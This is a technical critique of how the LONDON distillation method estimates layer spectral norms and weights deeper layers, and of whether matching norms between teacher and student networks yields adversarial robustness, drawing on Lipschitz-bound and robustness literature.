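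- Let W = diag(1, 3), which keeps the first coordinate and triples the second. Then We₁ = e₁, and the estimate is (e₁·e₁)² = 1. The true squared norm is 9. The batch has no component in the direction that W stretches most.
- Let W be a quarter turn followed by multiplication by 5. Then We₁ = 5e₂, which is perpendicular to e₁, so the estimate is 0. The true squared norm is 25. Here the layer stretches the one input it receives by the full factor of 5, and the estimate is still zero.

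Adding a second image with the feature vector e₂ makes F square, and the estimates become 9 and 25, as they should be.

The failure in the second example comes from comparing outputs with inputs, and something similar can happen in ordinary networks. If we renumber a layer's output channels and renumber the next layer's inputs to match, the network computes the same function and every spectral norm stays the same, but the inner products between inputs and outputs change. For the identity layer and the input e₁, the estimate is 1, but it drops to 0 after we swap the two output channels. This is awkward for a method meant to copy a property of the network as a function. Residual blocks with a plain skip connection are less affected, because adding the input to the output forces both to use the same channel order.

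Real batches contain far fewer images than each feature vector has entries. In WideResNet 28-4, LONDON's teacher for four of the seven CIFAR-100 pairs, feature vectors inside the three groups of blocks have 65,536, 32,768 and 16,384 entries. A batch of 128 images, the usual size for such networks, spans less than 1% of those dimensions. The estimate might therefore be far too low. For example, suppose the d × d weights of a fully connected layer are independent random numbers with mean zero and equal variance. The layer's squared spectral norm is proportional to d, but the estimate from N orthonormal features that do not depend on the weights is proportional to N. With d = 16,384 and N = 128, the estimate is about 1/128 of the true value.

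Training tends to line features up with the directions a layer amplifies, so the shortfall is probably smaller in a trained network than with random weights. But it may differ between teacher and student. With random weights, a student half as wide as its teacher, with the same true norm, would get an estimate twice as high. The norm-matching loss would then push the student's norm below the teacher's.

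### Features of different images are often similar

All of this assumes that the features are orthogonal. Shang and colleagues support that assumption by citing work on the similarity of features, which they take to show that features in a well-trained network have "strong mutual linear independence". Linear independence is a much weaker condition than orthogonality. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0.1) are linearly independent but nearly parallel, since the cosine of the angle between them is 0.995.

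One of the works they cite, *Similarity-Preserving Knowledge Distillation* (Tung and Mori, 2019), suggests the opposite. It starts from the observation that similar images produce similar features in a trained network. Tung and Mori took CIFAR-10 batches of 128 images, sorted by class, and computed the inner products between the last convolutional layer's features for every pair of images. The resulting matrices have bright blocks along the diagonal, which show that features are mostly similar within a class and different between classes. The blocks are clearer in a network with 2.2 million parameters than in one with 0.2 million. If that holds generally, the assumption fails by different amounts in a large teacher and a small student, and the resulting errors do not cancel when the loss subtracts one estimate from the other. *Neural Collapse Inspired Knowledge Distillation* builds a distillation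 loss on the extreme form of this pattern, in which a well-trained network's features collapse towards the centre of their class.

This matters more often in CIFAR-10, where about a tenth of the pairs in a batch share a class, than in CIFAR-100, the main test of LONDON, where about a hundredth do. Another source of similarity affects every pair. A ReLU leaves no negative entries, so two feature vectors taken after one have a positive inner product unless no entry is positive in both. Suppose the entries before the ReLU are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Afterwards their mean is 0.40 and their mean square is 0.5, so two unrelated feature vectors have a cosine of about 0.40²/0.5 = 0.32.

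Similarity raises the estimate, and the identity layer shows by how much. Its output is its input, so T = (FᵀF)², which depends only on how alike the features are. If all pairs among N feature vectors have cosine c, the largest eigenvalue of T is (1 + (N − 1)c)². The true squared norm is 1, and for N = 128 the estimates are:

| Cosine between any two feature vectors | Estimate of the squared norm |
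|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 5.2 |
| 0.1 | 188 |
| 0.32 | about 1,700 |

A tiny similarity shared by all pairs of features adds up to a large error. The estimate can be much too high because features are similar, or much too low because the batch covers few directions, and the method doesn't show which error is larger at a given block.

This suggests another reason LONDON might improve accuracy. When a residual block changes its input only a little, matching the largest eigenvalue of T in teacher and student also roughly matches the largest eigenvalue of their similarity matrices. Tung and Mori train a student to copy the teacher's whole similarity matrix. Across five teacher-student pairs on CIFAR-10, this cut the student's error by 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points compared with training on labels, and it beat ordinary distillation in all five. So some of LONDON's gain may come from copying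 similarities instead of smoothness. Shang and colleagues did not compare LONDON with Tung and Mori's method, and none of their experiments separates the two effects.

### The correlation maps

In their paper on binary networks, Shang and colleagues call the independence assumption the core of their derivation. They test it by plotting the correlations between the features of images in the same batch, for both full-precision and binary features. In these plots, each image's features correlate only with themselves. The researchers consider this strong support for the assumption.

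The maps do rule out gross violations, such as most features in a batch being almost identical, but they cannot rule out the errors in the table, because a reader would struggle to tell a cosine of 0.01 or even 0.1 from zero by colour. The derivation also uses plain inner products, whereas the usual correlation coefficient first subtracts each vector's mean. In the ReLU example above, two unrelated feature vectors have a correlation of about zero but a cosine of 0.32. If the maps show ordinary correlations, they could look perfect even when the features inflate the estimate a thousandfold. Shang and colleagues also don't mention sorting the images by class. Without sorting, similar pairs would appear as scattered dots instead of blocks.

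The assumption is easier to defend for the binary features themselves. Their entries are 1 and −1, so two of them are orthogonal when they agree in exactly half their entries. This removes the problem with the ReLU but not the batch-size problem.

### Scaling, shapes and convolutions

For G = WF to hold after scaling, one has to divide each output by the length of the corresponding *input*. The formulas in the LONDON paper scale a layer's features to length 1, and since one block's output is the next block's input, a literal reading scales the outputs to length 1 as well. That would erase the stretching that the method is meant to measure. Suppose W doubles every vector and the only input is 10e₁, so the output is 20e₁ and the true squared norm is 4:

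| What one divides by | Inner product | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output both by the input's length | 1 × 2 | 4 |
| Input and output each by its own length | 1 × 1 | 1 |
| Nothing | 10 × 20 | 40,000 |

In the second version, doubling all the weights leaves the estimate unchanged, so the loss would compare angles between features and be unrelated to norms. The description of the retention matrix for binary networks includes no scaling. Binary features with d entries have length √d, so without scaling the estimate would grow with the square of the layer's width. LCR-BNN uses the ratio of two estimates for the same layer, which would cancel this effect only if the full-precision features had the same length. It is unclear from the papers which version was used in the experiments, but the released code should show this.

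The code should also show what happens when a block changes the shape of its features. In WideResNet 28-4, the block between the first and second groups takes in 65,536 entries and outputs 32,768, so the inner product of its input and output is undefined. Averaging each channel over the whole image would not help, since the number of channels doubles from 64 to 128. If the compared blocks are whole groups, as they might well be in a method that skips layers, all three change shape and the formula applies to none of them. Any fix, such as pooling or projecting one side, adds a stretching factor that the derivation does not account for.

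Shang and colleagues say that their analysis covers convolutions because the kernel, the small array of weights that slides over the image, can be rearranged into a matrix with one row per output channel. But that matrix can have a smaller norm than the convolution. For example, a single-channel 3 × 3 kernel of ones becomes a row of nine ones, with spectral norm 3. If the image wraps around at its edges, the convolution makes every pixel of a constant-brightness image nine times as bright, so its norm is 9. For 3 × 3 kernels with stride 1, where the kernel moves one pixel at a time, the true norm is between one and three times the norm of the rearranged matrix. Over ten such layers, a product bound computed from the rearranged matrices could be too low by a factor of up to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. This error doesn't affect the transmitting matrix, which is computed from the features that the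 real convolution produces.

### The case for measuring on real data

A better defence of the method is that its estimate should differ from the spectral norm, because real images may never produce features in the direction that a layer stretches most. In the example with W = diag(1, 3), if a network only ever receives multiples of e₁, the fact that W would triple e₂ has no effect on its output. An average-case measure might therefore be more useful than an exact worst-case one for copying what a teacher does with real images.

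This is a reasonable position, but it doesn't justify the estimate of 0 for the quarter turn, where the data did contain the stretched direction. Using FᵀWᵀWF, which the derivation reaches in step 3, would fix this. It equals GᵀG, so we can compute it from the outputs alone, without requiring FFᵀ = I or equal dimensions. It gives 25 for the quarter turn and 1 for diag(1, 3), so it measures exactly the stretching of the features that occur. Dividing its largest eigenvalue by that of FᵀF corrects for similar features. For a linear layer without bias, the result never exceeds the true squared norm, whatever the batch.

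Even the corrected version compares the sizes of features, whereas a Lipschitz constant limits how fast they change. With a bias or a non-linearity, the two can differ widely. The function 0.1h + 10 has a slope of 0.1 everywhere, but at h = 1 its output is 10.1 times its input. Measuring smoothness on real data requires derivatives. CLEVER, one of the methods that Luo and colleagues review, samples many points near an input, computes the length of the gradient at each, and uses extreme value statistics to estimate the largest gradient in the neighbourhood. This estimates the local Lipschitz constant of a whole network, without a guarantee. Fast-Lip, also in their review, gives a guaranteed upper bound for ReLU networks. It works out which ReLUs stay on or off throughout the neighbourhood and allows for both possibilities in the rest.

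### Getting the norm from the weights

By 2021 the direct calculation was already practical, because Scaman and Virmaux had shown how to run power iteration on a convolution without writing out its matrix. Shang and colleagues believed it took too much computation, which would have been a reason to use the transmitting matrix. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes two early uses of spectral norms in training. Yoshida and Miyato penalised them in 2017, and Miyato and colleagues proposed spectral normalisation for image generators in 2018. Shang and colleagues cite both for power iteration, but apply it to the transmitting matrix.

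The direct method also has errors, but we know their direction and how they shrink. Luo and colleagues bound the error after k steps by a term of order (σ₂/σ₁)ᵏ, where σ₁ and σ₂ are the two largest singular values. If σ₂ is 90% of σ₁, that factor is 0.59 after five steps and 0.005 after 50. Training does not need 50 steps each time, because the weights barely change between updates, so the previous vector remains a good starting point. For this reason, *Rank-Aware Spectral Bounds on Attention Logits for Stable Low-Precision Training* (2026) uses one step per forward pass, on matrices in large language models that would have 67 million entries if written out. If the norm suddenly grows by some factor, the estimate is too low by at most that factor until the next update.

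Shortcuts for convolutions have a longer history, which *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) traces. Miyato and colleagues used the norm of the rearranged kernel, and later researchers replaced it with power iteration on the convolution itself. An exact formula also exists for convolutions that have stride 1 and wrap around at the image's edges. A Fourier transform splits such a convolution into one small matrix per spatial frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input channel. The convolution's norm is the largest spectral norm among these matrices. For the kernel of ones, frequency zero gives the correct norm of 9. Most networks pad the edges with zeros instead, which makes the formula an approximation, sometimes with a large error. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) treats both cases.

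*Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) rescales kernels to a norm of at most 1, using the Fourier formula where that is practical and five steps of power iteration elsewhere. Only the Fourier formula guarantees the limit, because power iteration can underestimate the norm and leave the rescaled kernel's norm slightly above 1.

An upper bound is safer where a guarantee matters. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) computes one by starting with G₁ = W and repeatedly setting Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ. The bound is the square root of the sum of squared entries of Gₜ, raised to the power 1/2ᵗ⁻¹. For diag(1, 3), whose norm is 3, the first three bounds are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001. Unlike power iteration, Gram iteration requires writing out the matrix. *On the Upper Bounds for the Matrix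 Spectral Norm* (2025) presents Counterbalance, which doesn't require this either. It uses three products with the matrix to compute a number that exceeds the norm with a chosen probability. On the Jacobian of a ResNet, with a 5% chance of the bound falling below the norm, its mean error was 25.8, compared with 36.8 and 38.6 for two simpler methods.

A norm-matching loss needs accurate, differentiable estimates, but they don't have to come with a guarantee. Power iteration on the weights provides such estimates for single layers. A whole residual block is harder because it isn't a matrix, but power iteration on its Jacobian at real inputs would measure how much the block stretches small changes around those inputs. LONDON's experiments include neither version. Comparing its method with them would show whether its accuracy gains depend on the norms at all.

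## Why deeper layers are weighted more heavily

In the norm-matching loss, the depth weight β makes later blocks count for more. Suppose LONDON compares four blocks and β = 2. The loss divides the four differences by 8, 4, 2 and 1 before squaring them, so the squared differences get weights of 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. The last block has three quarters of the total weight and the first has about 1%. With β = 1.1, the weights would be nearly even, at 0.56, 0.68, 0.83 and 1. LCR-BNN, the paper on binary networks, weights its blocks in the same proportions. Shang and colleagues don't give the value of β they used in either paper, so it is unclear how strongly their experiments favoured later blocks.

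Both sums leave out the last layer, so it has no weight in the norm loss. A student could therefore triple its logits and its product bound without changing that loss. Only the other loss terms discourage this, because tripling the logits changes the student's probabilities.

### Two published reasons

The LONDON paper justifies β only by saying that later features are "closer to the features performing tasks". This fits badly with a loss that ignores the layer closest to the task. It also assumes that a block's norm matters more when its features are more directly useful for classification, and Shang and colleagues give no evidence for that. A fault in the first block affects everything after it, because later blocks can only work with what earlier blocks pass on.

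Shang and colleagues give a different reason in their paper on binary networks. Their norm estimate assumes that different images produce nearly orthogonal features, and they write that later layers have "stronger mutual linear independence". If so, the estimates are more reliable in those layers and should get more weight. This reason concerns measurement error, so it would not apply if one computed the norms from the network's weights instead.

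For the claim about independence, they cite *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016). Alain and Bengio took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and, without changing it, trained a separate linear classifier, called a probe, on the features after each of its 16 blocks. The probes' error fell at every step but one, from 94% after the first block to 31% after the last, so the classes become easier to separate with a linear classifier as depth increases. The experiment does not compare the features of different images with each other, so it does not test the claim about independence.

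Classes can be easy to separate even when independence fails completely. If every cat image produces the feature vector (1, 0) and every dog image produces (0, 1), a linear classifier can separate them without error, even though all images of the same class have identical features. The within-class similarity that Tung and Mori found was in the last convolutional layer, near the blocks that β weights most heavily.

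A better argument that the estimates improve with depth is that the feature vectors get shorter. In WideResNet 28-4, they have a quarter as many entries in the third group of blocks as in the first, so the same batch covers four times the share of the dimensions. But a standard rule for combining noisy measurements is to weight each by the inverse of its error variance. By that rule, β = 2 is right only if the error variance falls fourfold from each block to the next, and neither paper measures the error at any block.

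### Equal leverage in the product bound

The product bound does not justify weighting deeper layers more heavily. If four layers have spectral norms of 3, 2, 1.5 and 2, their product is 18, and raising any one of the norms by 10% raises the product to 19.8. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that training could penalise each layer's Lipschitz bound, but they did not propose weighting the layers by depth.

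The bound gives a reason to weight layers by the size of their norms, because it responds to relative changes and LONDON compares absolute ones. Dividing each difference by the teacher's value would count equal relative errors equally. With teacher values of 9 and 4, the squared differences would then get weights of 1/81 and 1/16, a ratio of about 1 to 5, which is close to the ratio of 1 to 4 between neighbouring blocks at β = 2. So β happens to make roughly the right correction if the teacher's norms shrink with depth, but it makes the imbalance worse if they grow. None of this applies to LCR-BNN, which compares ratios.

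Batch normalisation limits what any weighting can achieve. *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* (Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues, 2026) proves that the Lipschitz constant of a normalised network can grow exponentially with depth even when every weight matrix has a spectral norm of 1. The proof uses two almost identical batches of inputs, one with linearly dependent columns and the other with nearly dependent columns. Repeated normalisation magnifies the small difference until the outputs are far apart. This is a worst case with specially chosen weights. It also relies on normalisation that computes its scale from the current batch, whereas a deployed classifier normally uses fixed scales saved from training.

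### What could favour later layers

One possible reason is that early layers are harder to compare when teacher and student have different designs. A PyramidNet and a ResNet-56 must both end with features that separate the same classes, but they may process edges and textures differently, so forcing their early norms to agree could do harm. Shang and colleagues noticed that distillation for object detection worked better between similar networks. In their segmentation results, however, MobileNet gained more than ResNet-18 from a ResNet teacher. This reason also can't apply to LCR-BNN, which compares a network with its own full-precision version.

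Another reason, specific to binary networks, is that rounding features to 1 or −1 introduces a new error at every layer, and a layer's norm amplifies all the errors that entered before it. If all norms are 1 and errors of equal size enter at the input and after each layer, the first layer acts on one error and the fourth on four, so the layers' effects on the total error grow as 1, 2, 3, 4. Before squaring, β = 2 gives weights of 1, 2, 4, 8, which are similar over four blocks but far too steep over ten. If the norms are above 1, the earliest errors grow most and dominate. These errors pass through nearly every layer, so the layers' effects become more even again. *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that weight norms at all layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 often rise well above 1.

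An attack on the input introduces only one error, which passes through every layer. The rounding-error argument for β therefore doesn't apply to adversarial robustness.

Measurements inside networks often show that attacks cause the largest disturbance in the late layers. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) describes a perturbation that grows gradually from layer to layer. *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems* (2019) compared adversarial perturbations with random ones of the same size in a residual network. In the third stage, the random perturbations shrank, but the adversarial ones grew sharply near the end, where they lined up closely with the direction that the final unit stretches most. These results support giving some attention to the norms of late layers.

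The growth is also uneven. *A Few Large Shifts* (Yun, Masukawa and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the change in features grew at each step between layers, for 12 combinations of dataset and network. Under attack, the largest step accounted for 70% of the summed growth factors on average. In 88% of attacked inputs, growth in at least one step exceeded the range seen with harmless image changes, compared with 4% of harmlessly altered inputs. If a few steps cause most of the damage, a weight that rises smoothly with depth will usually miss them or spread its effect too widely.

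### Where robustness arises

A disturbance that is largest in late layers may still be easiest to stop in early ones. *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* (2016) argues that a perturbation grows exponentially with the number of layers it has yet to pass through. In its test on CIFAR-10, adding noise to a single layer's weights reduced accuracy more the earlier that layer was. *Learning to Perturb Hidden Representations for Generalizable Deep Learning* (2026) also uses a geometric depth factor, to scale the perturbations it adds to features in training, and justifies it on the grounds that perturbations from early layers are amplified more.

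More direct evidence comes from experiments that make only part of a network robust. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, split VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules. They trained each network either adversarially or on clean images, then froze the modules on one side of a cut-off and retrained the others from scratch with the other method. On CIFAR-10, networks withstood a 200-step PGD attack only if their early modules had been trained adversarially. Retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on clean images removed its robustness but barely changed its clean accuracy. In a finer test on ResNet-18, the gain in robustness levelled off after the first seven layers. Middle modules mattered more on ImageNet, so "early" does not always mean the first layer or two.

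In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that robustness was even more concentrated in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They replaced its layers one after another with those of a version fine-tuned on adversarial images, and attacked each hybrid with AutoAttack at a radius of 4/255. On Caltech256, a set of object photographs, the original model's robust accuracy was 0%. It rose to 55.0% when they replaced only the embedding layer, which first processes the pixels, and to 80.7% when they also replaced the attention part of the first block. Replacing later layers added little, and on a dataset not used in the fine-tuning, replacing more of them lowered both clean and robust accuracy.

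Several smaller studies agree:

- Liu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Training Robust Deep Neural Networks via Adversarial Noise Propagation*, added adversarial noise to hidden layers during training and found that they needed to do so only in shallow ones.
- *Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that neutralising an attack's effects in the first layer alone restored high accuracy, while doing so only in the last few layers left it near zero.
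- *DeepProv* (2025) describes repairs to trained networks. Repairing a single layer raised accuracy under attack by about 55 points on average, roughly 85% of the gain from repairing all layers, and early layers gave the largest gains.
- *Neural Variability Enhances Artificial Network Robustness* (2026) tested random noise in different layers. Noise worked best in the convolutional layers and worse in the fully connected ones that follow. In the second layer, noise with a learned-style correlation structure gave 54% accuracy under a strong version of PGD, against 26% for unstructured noise.

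The last result needs some caution, because random noise can also make an attack's gradients less useful without making the network safer. "Structure" in that result means only that the noise is correlated across units.

Early layers also matter for robustness to natural corruptions, which Shang and colleagues tested in LCR-BNN. In *Robustness Emerges Early in Training Dynamics, but Is Not Preserved*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found that three established training methods improved a ResNet-50 almost entirely in its deeper layers. Shallow features were most stable early in training and then got worse. Resetting the shallow layers to an earlier state and training them slowly from there raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 43.1%.

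The main evidence on the other side comes from *IB-RAR* (2023), which penalizes hidden layers for keeping information about the input. Without adversarial training, applying this penalty to the last few layers gave more robustness than applying it to all of them. But the effect can be tiny. For a ResNet-18 on SVHN, a set of house-number images in ten classes, applying the penalty to the best single layer gave 6.13% accuracy under attack, below the 10% expected from random guessing.

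Most of this evidence counts against neglecting early layers when the aim is robustness, but it doesn't show that matching their norms would help. Nie and colleagues found that the robust embedding layer amplifies coarse image patterns and suppresses the fine ones that attacks tend to use. A spectral norm measures only the largest amplification, so it could rise even as the layer suppresses fine patterns more strongly. *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* (2020) found that layers of adversarially trained networks have norms similar to or larger than those of ordinary networks.

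### An experiment that would settle it

Both papers by Shang and colleagues vary λ, and neither reports varying β. A fair test would compare rising, uniform and falling weights while keeping their total fixed. Otherwise a change in β would also change the overall strength of the norm loss: for four blocks, the weights add up to 1.33 at β = 2, to 4 at β = 1 and to 85 at β = 1/2. The shares would be:

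| Weighting | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising (β = 2) | 1.2% | 4.7% | 18.8% | 75.3% |
| Uniform (β = 1) | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Falling (β = 1/2) | 75.3% | 18.8% | 4.7% | 1.2% |

Each weighting should use relative errors and have its own λ, chosen on validation images. Two further comparisons would distinguish between the possible reasons for β. If weighting deeper layers more heavily helps only because later estimates are more reliable, the advantage should disappear when the norms are estimated by power iteration on the network's weights. If it helps because early layers of different designs don't correspond, the advantage should disappear when teacher and student share a design. With three weightings, two ways of estimating norms, two teacher-student pairs and five runs of each, the experiment requires training 60 students, which is feasible on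 CIFAR-100.

The results should include clean accuracy, the norms the students reach, and robust accuracy under AutoAttack at several radii. Small radii are essential, because students trained only on clean images would probably all score near zero at 8/255. Repeating the test with a robust teacher would show whether the best weighting depends on what the teacher can pass on. A fourth option is to learn the weights. Nasir, Javed and colleagues (2026) did this for adversarial training in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection*, using a score for how much an attack changes each layer's features relative to their size. Their network had only two hidden layers and classified records of network traffic, so the study is weak evidence about deep image classifiers, but the same score would be easy to compute for a student and could replace a fixed β.

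## From layer norms to robustness: where the inference holds and fails

Even if the norm-matching loss gave every layer of the student, including the last, exactly the same true spectral norm as its partner in the teacher, the student would not necessarily be as robust as the teacher. The two networks would have the same product bound, but equal layer norms don't guarantee similar Lipschitz constants, and similar Lipschitz constants don't guarantee similar robustness. A weaker version of the inference from layer norms to robustness does hold, and some networks are designed around it.

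### Equal norms, different networks

Take two layers without biases. The first is W₁ = diag(10, 0.1) in both networks, and only the second differs:

| | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
| W₁ | diag(10, 0.1) | diag(10, 0.1) |
| W₂ | diag(10, 0.1) | diag(0.1, 10) |
| Spectral norms | 10 and 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Product bound | 100 | 100 |
| Combined map W₂W₁ | diag(100, 0.01) | diag(1, 1) |
| Lipschitz constant | 100 | 1 |

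Both of the teacher's layers stretch the first coordinate, whereas the student's second layer shrinks what its first layer stretched. Putting a ReLU between the layers changes neither constant. The norm-matching loss is zero here, and it would still be zero if the roles were reversed, making the student 100 times rougher than its teacher. Matching all the singular values would not help, because both versions of W₂ have the same two, 10 and 0.1. The constant also depends on how the layers' singular directions line up, and with these singular values and no ReLU, it can be anything from 1 to 100.

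The same function can also have different product bounds. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so we can scale up the weights entering a hidden unit and scale down the weights leaving it by the same factor without changing what the network computes. In the student above, we can divide the weight into the first unit by 10 and multiply the weight out of it by 10, then do the reverse for the second unit. Both matrices become diag(1, 1), and the product bound falls from 100 to 1. A norm-matching loss could therefore penalise a student that computes the same function as its teacher.

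An exact match between the layer norms is also a generous assumption. If each of 50 layers has a norm 5% above the teacher's, the student's product bound is about 11 times as high.

### How loose the bound is in trained networks

Scaman and Virmaux showed that the bound is exact only if the direction that one layer stretches most comes out of the ReLU along the direction that the next layer stretches most. In practice these directions tend to be misaligned. If they are random and each layer has a single dominant direction, a better bound is smaller by a factor of π for each ReLU layer, or about 100 times smaller for five linear layers. The gain shrinks when other directions also matter: if the second singular value is 10% of the first, their formula multiplies the bound by 0.54 per ReLU layer instead of 0.32, and at 50% it gives no improvement.

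They built a method on this idea, SeqLip, which searches for the worst on/off pattern of the ReLUs between each pair of layers. They tested it on networks with two inputs and 20 units per layer, trained on synthetic data, because with only two inputs a grid search finds the true Lipschitz constant almost exactly. The last column is the product bound divided by the grid-search value.

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search | Overestimate by the product bound |
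|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 | 5 times |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 | 19 times |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 | 45 times |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 | 1,126 times |

The networks with four and seven layers have almost the same Lipschitz constant, but their product bounds differ by a factor of nine. The four-layer network would have to raise its norms by an average of 73% per layer to reach the bound of a seven-layer teacher, even though its actual constant already almost matches the teacher's. Ranking networks by their bounds can also give the wrong order. The five-layer network is slightly steeper than the seven-layer one, but its bound is less than half as large.

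The gap is wider in image classifiers. For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, Scaman and Virmaux got a product bound of 4.5 million and a SeqLip bound of 820,000. The steepest slope their search found was 108, though it probably missed steeper ones. For AlexNet, SeqLip lowered the bound from 36 million to 5.45 million.

Some methods give tighter bounds but need a lot of time or memory. Luo and colleagues describe LipSDP, which uses the limits on an activation function's slope to turn the problem of bounding the Lipschitz constant into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation. They also describe an integer-programming method that gives exact constants for ReLU networks in two non-Euclidean norms, but only for small networks. In tests reported in *Analytical bounds on the local Lipschitz constants of ReLU networks* (2021), SeqLip produced no bound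 for VGG-16, a standard image classifier, within 48 hours, and another method ran out of memory on every network larger than a small digit classifier.

Skip connections also loosen the bound. Luo and colleagues prove a bound for networks with branches that multiplies the constants along each path from input to output, then adds the products. In a stack of 16 residual blocks, the signal can go through or around each inner part, which gives 2¹⁶ paths. Even if every inner part has a constant of 1, the bound is 65,536.

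### Measuring slopes at real images

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant by taking the largest spectral norm of the network's Jacobian across the training images. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the product bound was about 40 orders of magnitude higher. It was already around 10²⁷ before training.

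With a gap that size, the true constant could be almost anywhere. Khromov and Singh argue that, for realistic inputs, it is close to the lower value, and they offer several kinds of evidence:

- In a toy problem with two inputs and three classes, the steepest slope at a training point was 135.8. Sampling a million points across the whole input square raised this only to 144.2, while the product bound was 389.1.
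- They took the 1,000 ImageNet images at which a ResNet-18 was steepest and blended them to make a million new inputs. The slopes were larger at these blends, but by less than a factor of two.
- On CIFAR-10, measuring slopes at adversarially perturbed training images raised the lower bound only marginally.

The toy problem also suggests why measuring steepness at the training points works. The network was steepest near the boundaries between classes, and some training points lie close to those boundaries. The measurement is good evidence about typical inputs, but it can miss a steep spot that nobody sampled, so it proves nothing about any particular image. One measurement on the full ImageNet training set also takes almost as much computation as training the network, so Khromov and Singh used a subset of 200,000 images for ResNet-50.

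The product bound can rise and fall with the measured slopes even when its value is far too large. When Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, both rose, peaked near the width at which a network can just fit its training data, and then fell. But in a fully connected network with 256 units per hidden layer, both grew about 65-fold during training, whereas with 65,536 units the measured slope grew 40-fold and the product bound only 10-fold. The relation between the two depends on width and, as the table above shows, on depth, and a student usually differs from its teacher in at least one of these.

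Part of the size of a teacher's layer norms may also have little to do with what the teacher has learned. Luo and colleagues review a mathematical model of training in which gradient noise always increases the product bound, and does so more strongly at higher learning rates. If the model is right, a student that copies its teacher's norms is partly copying the effects of how long the teacher was trained and with what settings.

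### From a small constant to robustness

Even the exact global Lipschitz constant can be misleading, because it covers inputs that never occur. The function x + 999·ReLU(x − 1) has a slope of 1 up to x = 1 and a slope of 1,000 beyond it. If x is a pixel value between 0 and 1, no valid input reaches the steep part, but the global constant is still 1,000. A small-radius attack depends only on the local constant and the margin near the image.

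The best theoretical argument for penalising norms gets around this by asking only for an upper bound. Cross-entropy changes at most √2 times as fast as the logits, so for a network with Lipschitz constant L and any perturbation no longer than ε,

loss after the attack ≤ loss on the clean input + √2·L·ε.

Averaging over the data gives a bound on the loss that adversarial training tries to lower. With a clean loss of 0.10, L = 1 and ε = 0.14, the loss under attack is at most 0.30. *Lipschitz Networks and Distributional Robustness* (Cranko, Kornblith and colleagues, 2018) proves a more general result, which covers any shift of the data distribution up to a given average distance and includes attacks on single images as a special case. The paper then replaces L with the product of the layer norms, and that product with an average of powers of the norms. This gives almost the same penalty that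 Yoshida and Miyato proposed in 2017, except that the theory sets its weight according to the size of the attack.

This justifies making norms small, but not matching them to a teacher's. If the product bound is 36 million, as for AlexNet, the inequality above allows the loss to rise by about 7 million at ε = 0.14, which is too loose to guarantee any robustness. Cranko and colleagues note that every added layer can introduce more slack.

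Robustness doesn't imply small layer norms either, as *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness* showed with adversarially trained networks. This doesn't contradict the theory, because such networks could have wider margins or be smooth only near real images, or the directions each layer stretches most may not line up from one layer to the next. Layer norms don't measure any of these properties.

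A small Lipschitz constant doesn't have to rule out accuracy. Suppose any two images from different classes are at least 2r apart, and give each class a logit equal to minus the distance from the input to the nearest labelled image of that class. Each logit changes by at most the distance the input moves, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. At a labelled image, the correct logit is 0 and the others are at most −2r, so no perturbation shorter than r can change the prediction. Cranko and colleagues credit Huster, Chiang and Chadha with a related 2018 proof that a robust binary classifier with a finite Lipschitz constant exists. But such constructions only show that smooth and accurate functions exist. A nearest-image classifier can be perfect on its labelled images and poor on new ones, and an ordinary network with small layer norms may be unable to represent a classifier that does better.

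### Networks built to make the bound tight

In ReLU networks, the product of the layers' spectral norms can overestimate the Lipschitz constant, as the function |x| shows. Its Lipschitz constant is 1. A network with one hidden layer can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but both layers then have a spectral norm of √2, so the product bound is 2. No other choice of weights gives a smaller product. Units with positive incoming weights must produce the slope of 1 at large positive x, and units with negative incoming weights must produce the slope of −1 at large negative x. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, each group adds at least 1 to the product of the two norms. If we limit both norms to 1, the steepest multiple of |x| the network can compute is |x|/2, which halves the margin.

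Anil and colleagues proposed a different activation function, GroupSort, that removes the problem, and Luo and colleagues review it. GroupSort splits a layer's features into groups and sorts each group in ascending order. Sorting preserves the vector's length because it only rearranges the numbers, whereas a ReLU shortens the vector whenever it sets a negative number to zero. To compute |x|, the first layer outputs x/√2 and −x/√2. GroupSort puts −|x|/√2 first and |x|/√2 second, and the last layer subtracts the first from the second and divides by √2, which gives |x|. Both layers have a spectral norm of 1.

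The weight matrices must preserve length too, which means keeping them orthogonal during training. Luo and colleagues describe several ways to do this:

- Björck orthogonalisation repeatedly replaces W by W(I + ½(I − WᵀW)). This moves each singular value towards 1 and leaves the directions alone. A singular value of 0.5 becomes 0.69, 0.87, 0.975 and 0.999 in four rounds.
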